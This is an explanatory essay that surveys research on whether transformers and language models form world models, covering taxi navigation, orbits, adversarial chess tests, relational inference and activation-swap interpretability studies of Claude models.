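Researchers tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their data covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points, and a probe suggested that they encoded the taxi's current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models often treated two routes to the same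 corner as if they had led to different places, and their route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours.

A rerun in "Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models" suggests that training can repair part of this. The models trained on random journeys and went through the data six times instead of once. An ordinary next-token model then produced valid routes between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and 85% of the time when a random legal turn replaced its chosen one at three-quarters of the steps. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95% with these detours. However, it gave identical continuations for two routes to the same corner only 71% of the time, and its reconstructed map still contained some false streets.

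### Orbits without a law of gravity

In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found were nothing like this, and they differed from one set of solar systems to another.

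Predicting what something will do doesn't require the right account of why it does it. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of planets well, but it also implied that the Moon was twice as far from the Earth at some times as at others.

How much this counts against understanding depends on what we expect. Kepler understood something about planets when he described their orbits as ellipses, before anyone had Newton's law of gravity, so a good description of motion need not include forces. But Kepler's laws apply to every planet, while the formulas recovered from the transformer changed with the sample. That suggests the transformer learned a collection of local methods, rather like the rules of thumb in Othello-GPT.

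### Chess against a hostile opponent

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard called soundness. A chess model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move shows that it is unsound. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million weights, on various collections of games. The models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games.

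The researchers then had each model play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves, choosing each one to maximize the probability the model gave to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. A model trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97% of its games. A model trained on 16 million games between people did so in just under 40%, but that rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. The second model seems to have done better mostly because it steered play back to the kind of position people reach.

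Balogh and Jelasity also varied the training. Ordinary next-token training shows a model one actual move at a time, so the model can't easily distinguish an illegal move from a bad one that good players avoid. They tried an objective that trained the model on all the legal moves in a position at once. In most cases, the models trained this way made an illegal move in more of their games. Against an opponent that chose moves at random, for example, the model trained on people's games made an illegal move in 91% of its games with the new objective and 11% with the old one. Balogh and Jelasity nevertheless credit the new objective with some improvement in soundness. Part of the explanation is that no training game had lasted more than 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained with the new objective on large collections, suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point. The final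 failure rates therefore combine ordinary mistakes with a collapse in unusually long games. The collapse is evidence against a world model, because a bishop moves the same way however long the game has lasted.

Training the models to report the board as well made almost no difference. A probe often showed that a move was illegal even as the model chose it. In one test, the opponent tried to corrupt the board that the probe read. The model trained on people's games made some illegal moves, and the probe's board showed about 81% of them to be illegal. The model seems to have often represented the position correctly without using it to choose its move.

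This seems to contradict the Othello results, where editing the model's internal board changed its predicted moves, but the methods differ. Li and colleagues edited several layers, starting from the middle of the network, while Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, when a model may have finished using it. The chess result is good evidence that what an accurate probe finds can be irrelevant to what a model does next, but weaker evidence that chess models never use a board.

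Soundness is also a very high standard. Someone who followed a long chess game by ear, without seeing the board, would probably propose an illegal move eventually, especially if the opponent was trying to cause one. We would think they had lost track of the game and wouldn't conclude that they had never understood how bishops move.

### Drawing conclusions from separate facts

Someone who understands a place can use some facts about it to work out others. For example, if stepping left from one spot takes you to another, stepping right should take you back. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether models draw such conclusions. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 locations and actions that obeyed a rule, such as "left undoes right". They showed the models 95% of the possible steps and tested them on the other 5%, all of which followed from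 the rule and the steps the models had seen.

When the training paths showed every location along the way, three types of network learned the steps they were trained on but did no better than chance on the missing ones. When the same paths hid the intermediate locations, the models had to infer the location after each action. They then got 96% of the missing steps right for three of the rules, though they never learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

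The same thing happened to some extent with pretrained language models. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models with between 270 million and 4 billion weights on family facts about renamed people. Some read sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". Others read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leaves out Ines. Asked for Dana's grandparent, the models trained on the first kind of sentence were almost always wrong, while those trained on the second were right 73% of the time. Neither group learned that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child. (Having several children makes this harder, because the question no longer has a single answer.)

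Longer chains of reasoning were even harder. In one experiment with the artificial worlds, a model got 95% of the missing steps right when they followed directly from steps it had seen, but only 49% when it first had to infer another missing step. Training on longer paths with hidden locations raised the 49% to 95%.

Detkov and Thomson's results show that the form in which training presents facts can determine whether a model connects them. But the models were small and, as with the reversal curse, had to rely on facts stored in their weights, not facts in the conversation, so the results don't show that a large chatbot can't work out who Dana's grandparent is.

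Under favourable conditions, a transformer can learn a world model complete enough for another program to use. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained networks on sequences of actions from five standard planning problems, without describing the underlying states. They then extracted explicit rules for what each action requires and what it changes. Ordinary planning software could use these rules to reach new goals from new starting points. But the training data also included sequences marked as impossible, and web text seldom includes such labels.

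### Inside current language models

The language models people talk to are far larger than these experimental networks, and they can't be compared with a complete list of the world's rules. Researchers can still change a model's internal states and observe the effects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they found the activation pattern that, on average across a thousand varied texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens, can show which words are active inside a model that hasn't written them.

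Researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 such questions, swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer to match 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

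To test whether the pattern for "ant" already contained some of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs. Likewise, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

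Another experiment comes closer to what we would expect of a world model. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside a model, making the same change for each question, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model had a separate habit for each question, one change would not have altered all three answers. The full results, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, were more mixed. The expected answer appeared in 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Either the models handle numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't find the right patterns for them.

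Even when the lens shows a concept, a model may not use it for a given task. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" equally clearly in both tasks, but only the answer about authors depended on it. A model can therefore use a piece of information for one task and not for another, and a probe alone would not reveal this.

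The researchers also suppressed the most active of these patterns as a group, except those for the words the model was about to say. The model then became almost unable to answer questions that needed an unspoken middle step, but it could still judge whether a review was positive or pick out an answer from a text. Its performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when it could write out its working.

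Most of these results come from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small example with an open model. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express. The paper compares these patterns with a theory of conscious access in the brain, but it takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### From a world model to understanding

Knowing that a language model has some kind of world model doesn't settle whether it understands. Othello-GPT clearly tracks the board as it changes and uses that information. But its training games consisted of random moves, so it did not learn that the aim is to finish with more discs than the opponent. If it understands anything, it understands which moves are legal and little else about Othello.

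A world model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. San Diego is east of Reno, but in 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe showed that people tend to think it is west, because California is mostly west of Nevada. People's mental maps contain plenty of mistakes like this, and we don't conclude that they have no idea where anything is. How much a mistake matters depends on what it disrupts. Someone who is wrong about Reno can still drive around a closed road, but the false streets in the taxi models' maps caused trouble as soon as the models had to leave their usual routes.

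Whether a model uses its world model matters more. If understanding requires internal states that guide the output, a board representation that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use doesn't count, however accurate it is. On the performance reading, the board is irrelevant whether or not the model uses it, and the chess models' illegal moves count against them.

Understanding also requires that the same internal state serve many purposes. For example, replacing a model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" changes its answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. If changing one state inside a chatbot altered its answers about a region's borders, routes and neighbours in the right way, the chatbot would have more than an isolated memorised sentence. The published swaps mostly concern single facts about well-known things, and nobody has yet shown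 such coordinated changes for a whole region.

A world model of this kind doesn't answer the objections of Searle or of Bender and Koller. Othello consists almost entirely of its moves, so a network that represents how the moves relate to one another captures nearly all of the game. Central Africa, by contrast, contains hills and border posts, and a chatbot's map of the region might represent only relations among their names.

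Small models trained on a single task are a risky basis for conclusions about large ones. A large model has seen far more varied text, which may push it towards general methods because it can't have a separate shortcut for everything, but it also has room for a great many shortcuts. Results from small models can still disprove general claims. Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce an internal model that the network uses, and the taxi models show that a network can predict the next token almost perfectly without a coherent one. Any particular chatbot might or might not have a coherent internal model, and the answer may differ for chess, geography and family trees.
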